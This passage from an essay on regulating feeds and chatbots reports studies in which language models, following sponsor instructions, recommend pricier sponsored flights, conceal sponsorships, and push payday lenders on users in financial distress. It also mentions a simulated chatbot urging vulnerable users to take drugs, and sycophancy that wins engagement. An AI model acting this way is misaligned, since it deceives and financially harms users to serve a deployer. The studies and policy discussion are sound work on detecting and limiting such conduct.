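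These rules are meant to keep companies from training chatbots simply to hold people's attention, but they describe aims rather than results. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call OpenAI's Model Spec a "north star" and present tests of how well the company's models follow it.

OpenAI also decides what counts as beneficial time on its site. The Decoder reports that the company's real test is whether people come back and feel they are making progress. A sycophantic chatbot might pass that test, because users often prefer sycophantic ones.

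In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues want Anthropic to tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law. This would give outsiders a standard that the company doesn't control. It would help more with serious abuses than with ordinary cases, because human rights law doesn't settle whether Ruth's taste for outrage is in her deep interest.

### Chatbots with sponsors

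Advertising makes such promises harder to keep, because a sponsor may pay for a recommendation that isn't the best one for the user. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models play an assistant on a flight-booking site. The instructions encouraged but didn't require the models to favour certain sponsoring airlines. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the alternative, yet 18 of the 23 models recommended it more than half the time.

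In another test, the user had already chosen a flight from an airline that wasn't a sponsor, and the researchers checked whether the model mentioned a sponsored flight without disclosing the sponsorship. In a third, a user in financial trouble asked for advice from an assistant sponsored by payday lenders, which offer very expensive short-term loans. The table gives the results for five of the newer models in the study.

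| Model | Recommended the more expensive sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship when bringing up a sponsored flight | Recommended a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% | At least 60% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 69% | At least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% | At least 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |

Claude Opus 4.5 almost never recommended the lenders, which shows that a model can refuse such a request. But it hid sponsorships more often than the other four models. If distortion is influence that depends on the person not understanding it, the middle column matters most. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%).

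The developers have since released newer models, and the researchers wrote the sponsorship instructions themselves, so these rates don't describe advertising in any current product. They do show that training a model to be helpful didn't reliably make it put the user ahead of the business deploying it. This problem is different from preference shift because the traveller still wants a cheap flight, but the chatbot is serving the airline.

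In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on ten open models and two older OpenAI models, and looked for ways that users could protect themselves. The most effective was to ask for a neutral comparison table of all the flights. With this request, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open models and from 53% to zero for the OpenAI models. But the request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, which nearly dictates the answer, so we don't know how much the table helped.

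An instruction from the booking site to act only in the customer's interest had less effect, cutting GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%. Maier and colleagues found no similar defence against the payday lenders. The two OpenAI models promoted them in all 200 trials, and the open models in 958 of 1,000.

According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), US senator Edward Markey has introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban chatbot advertising to minors.

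### California's limits on feeds for minors

California's SB 976 bars platforms from sending minors feeds personalised using their past behaviour unless a parent gives verifiable consent, Stanciuc reports. The law also limits a minor's default feed to one hour a day and turns personalisation off by default. By 2027 platforms must assess whether each user is a minor. Judge Davila, who compared such feeds to a mirror, declined in August 2026 to suspend the contested parts of the law.

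The law could reduce both mismeasurement and preference shift. A feed that doesn't learn from a girl's clicks can't tailor itself to her impulses, and the time limit reduces its influence whatever the feed shows. If Inglehart is right that early experience shapes people's core values, that is also a good reason to start with the young.

But a feed without personalisation isn't necessarily better. The chronological feed that Guess and colleagues tested on Facebook was more civil but contained more content from untrustworthy sources. A teenager who found her favourite accounts through a personalised feed may also keep seeing their posts after it is turned off. The rules also depend on parents' consent, and a parent who consents just to end an argument may know little about how the feed works.

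### The Los Angeles verdict

Courts can also make companies pay for harm after it has happened. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health by designing their services to be addictive. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

Thousands of similar lawsuits are under way. The companies claimed immunity under Section 230, a US law that shields online services from liability for what other people post. In August the Ninth Circuit denied their appeal and let the cases proceed, according to CBS News' *Social media addiction lawsuits against Meta and TikTok can proceed, court rules*. The ruling doesn't establish that the companies harmed the plaintiffs.

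The threat of damages gives a company a reason to look for harmful features that no legislator has thought of. But these lawsuits concern addictive design and the injuries that users say it caused. If two years of angry posts left Ruth healthy but bored by serious news, she would have little to sue over, even if the feed had distorted what she wants. A verdict also doesn't tell companies exactly which designs are acceptable, so they may remove features that most users like or keep features whose harm is hard to prove in court.

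### Europe's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation of adults as well as children. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to "materially distort" people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. It must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

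This comes close to defining distortion by the process that produced it. The ban covers systems whose objective or effect is to distort behaviour, so it could apply to manipulation that a system learned in training without anyone planning it. It would probably cover the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulations, which encouraged vulnerable users to take drugs, if a company released it. The second ban might cover a chatbot that steered desperate people to payday lenders.

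Ruth's ordinary feed probably falls outside both, because it can work without deceiving her and her taste can drift without any single harmful decision. The European Commission's guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which can include personalised recommendations if the system is transparent and users have some control. The Act therefore covers the clearest cases of distortion but not most slow changes in preferences.

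### Whose judgement should decide?

Critics argue that the lawsuits rest on contested science. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), by Mike Masnick, quotes the psychologist Jacqueline Nesi on the dispute. Some researchers think that compulsive use of social media shares enough features with addiction, such as loss of control and continued use despite harm, to justify the diagnosis. Others consider the evidence weak, partly because it relies on self-reports. Nesi would reserve the word "addiction" for the small number of people who can't stop even though their use seriously impairs their lives. Masnick adds that broad restrictions harm the many people social media helps.

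Nesi thinks that using the word "addiction" narrowly strengthens the case for holding platforms responsible, because calling everyone an addict shifts attention from the product's design to the diagnosis of individuals. Restrictions on feeds also don't require anyone to be diagnosed with addiction. When Allcott and colleagues offered adults daily limits, most chose to use them.

A deeper objection is that these remedies replace users' judgement with someone else's. Officials decide which feeds are safe for teenagers, engineers decide which changes in taste to penalise, and Anthropic decides what counts as caring about a person's deep interests. Calvert makes this kind of objection to SB 976.

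Supporters can point out that companies already make such judgements when they choose how much a reply or a "like" counts, and that users have little say, but this doesn't show that officials would choose better. A more convincing reply is that many of these remedies could be optional for adults. Ruth could turn on a penalty for changes in her political tastes and leave it off for hobbies, which would also avoid the problem with woodworking. Disclosure rules interfere even less, since telling a traveller that an airline paid for a recommendation leaves the choice to him.

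Optional tools and disclosure help least in cases like the payday loans. Maier and colleagues point out that someone in financial distress is in no position to compare offers. A ban on advertising such loans through chatbots would replace the borrower's judgement with a regulator's, but the borrower in these tests had asked only for help with money, and the assistant named the lender because it was instructed to promote a sponsor.
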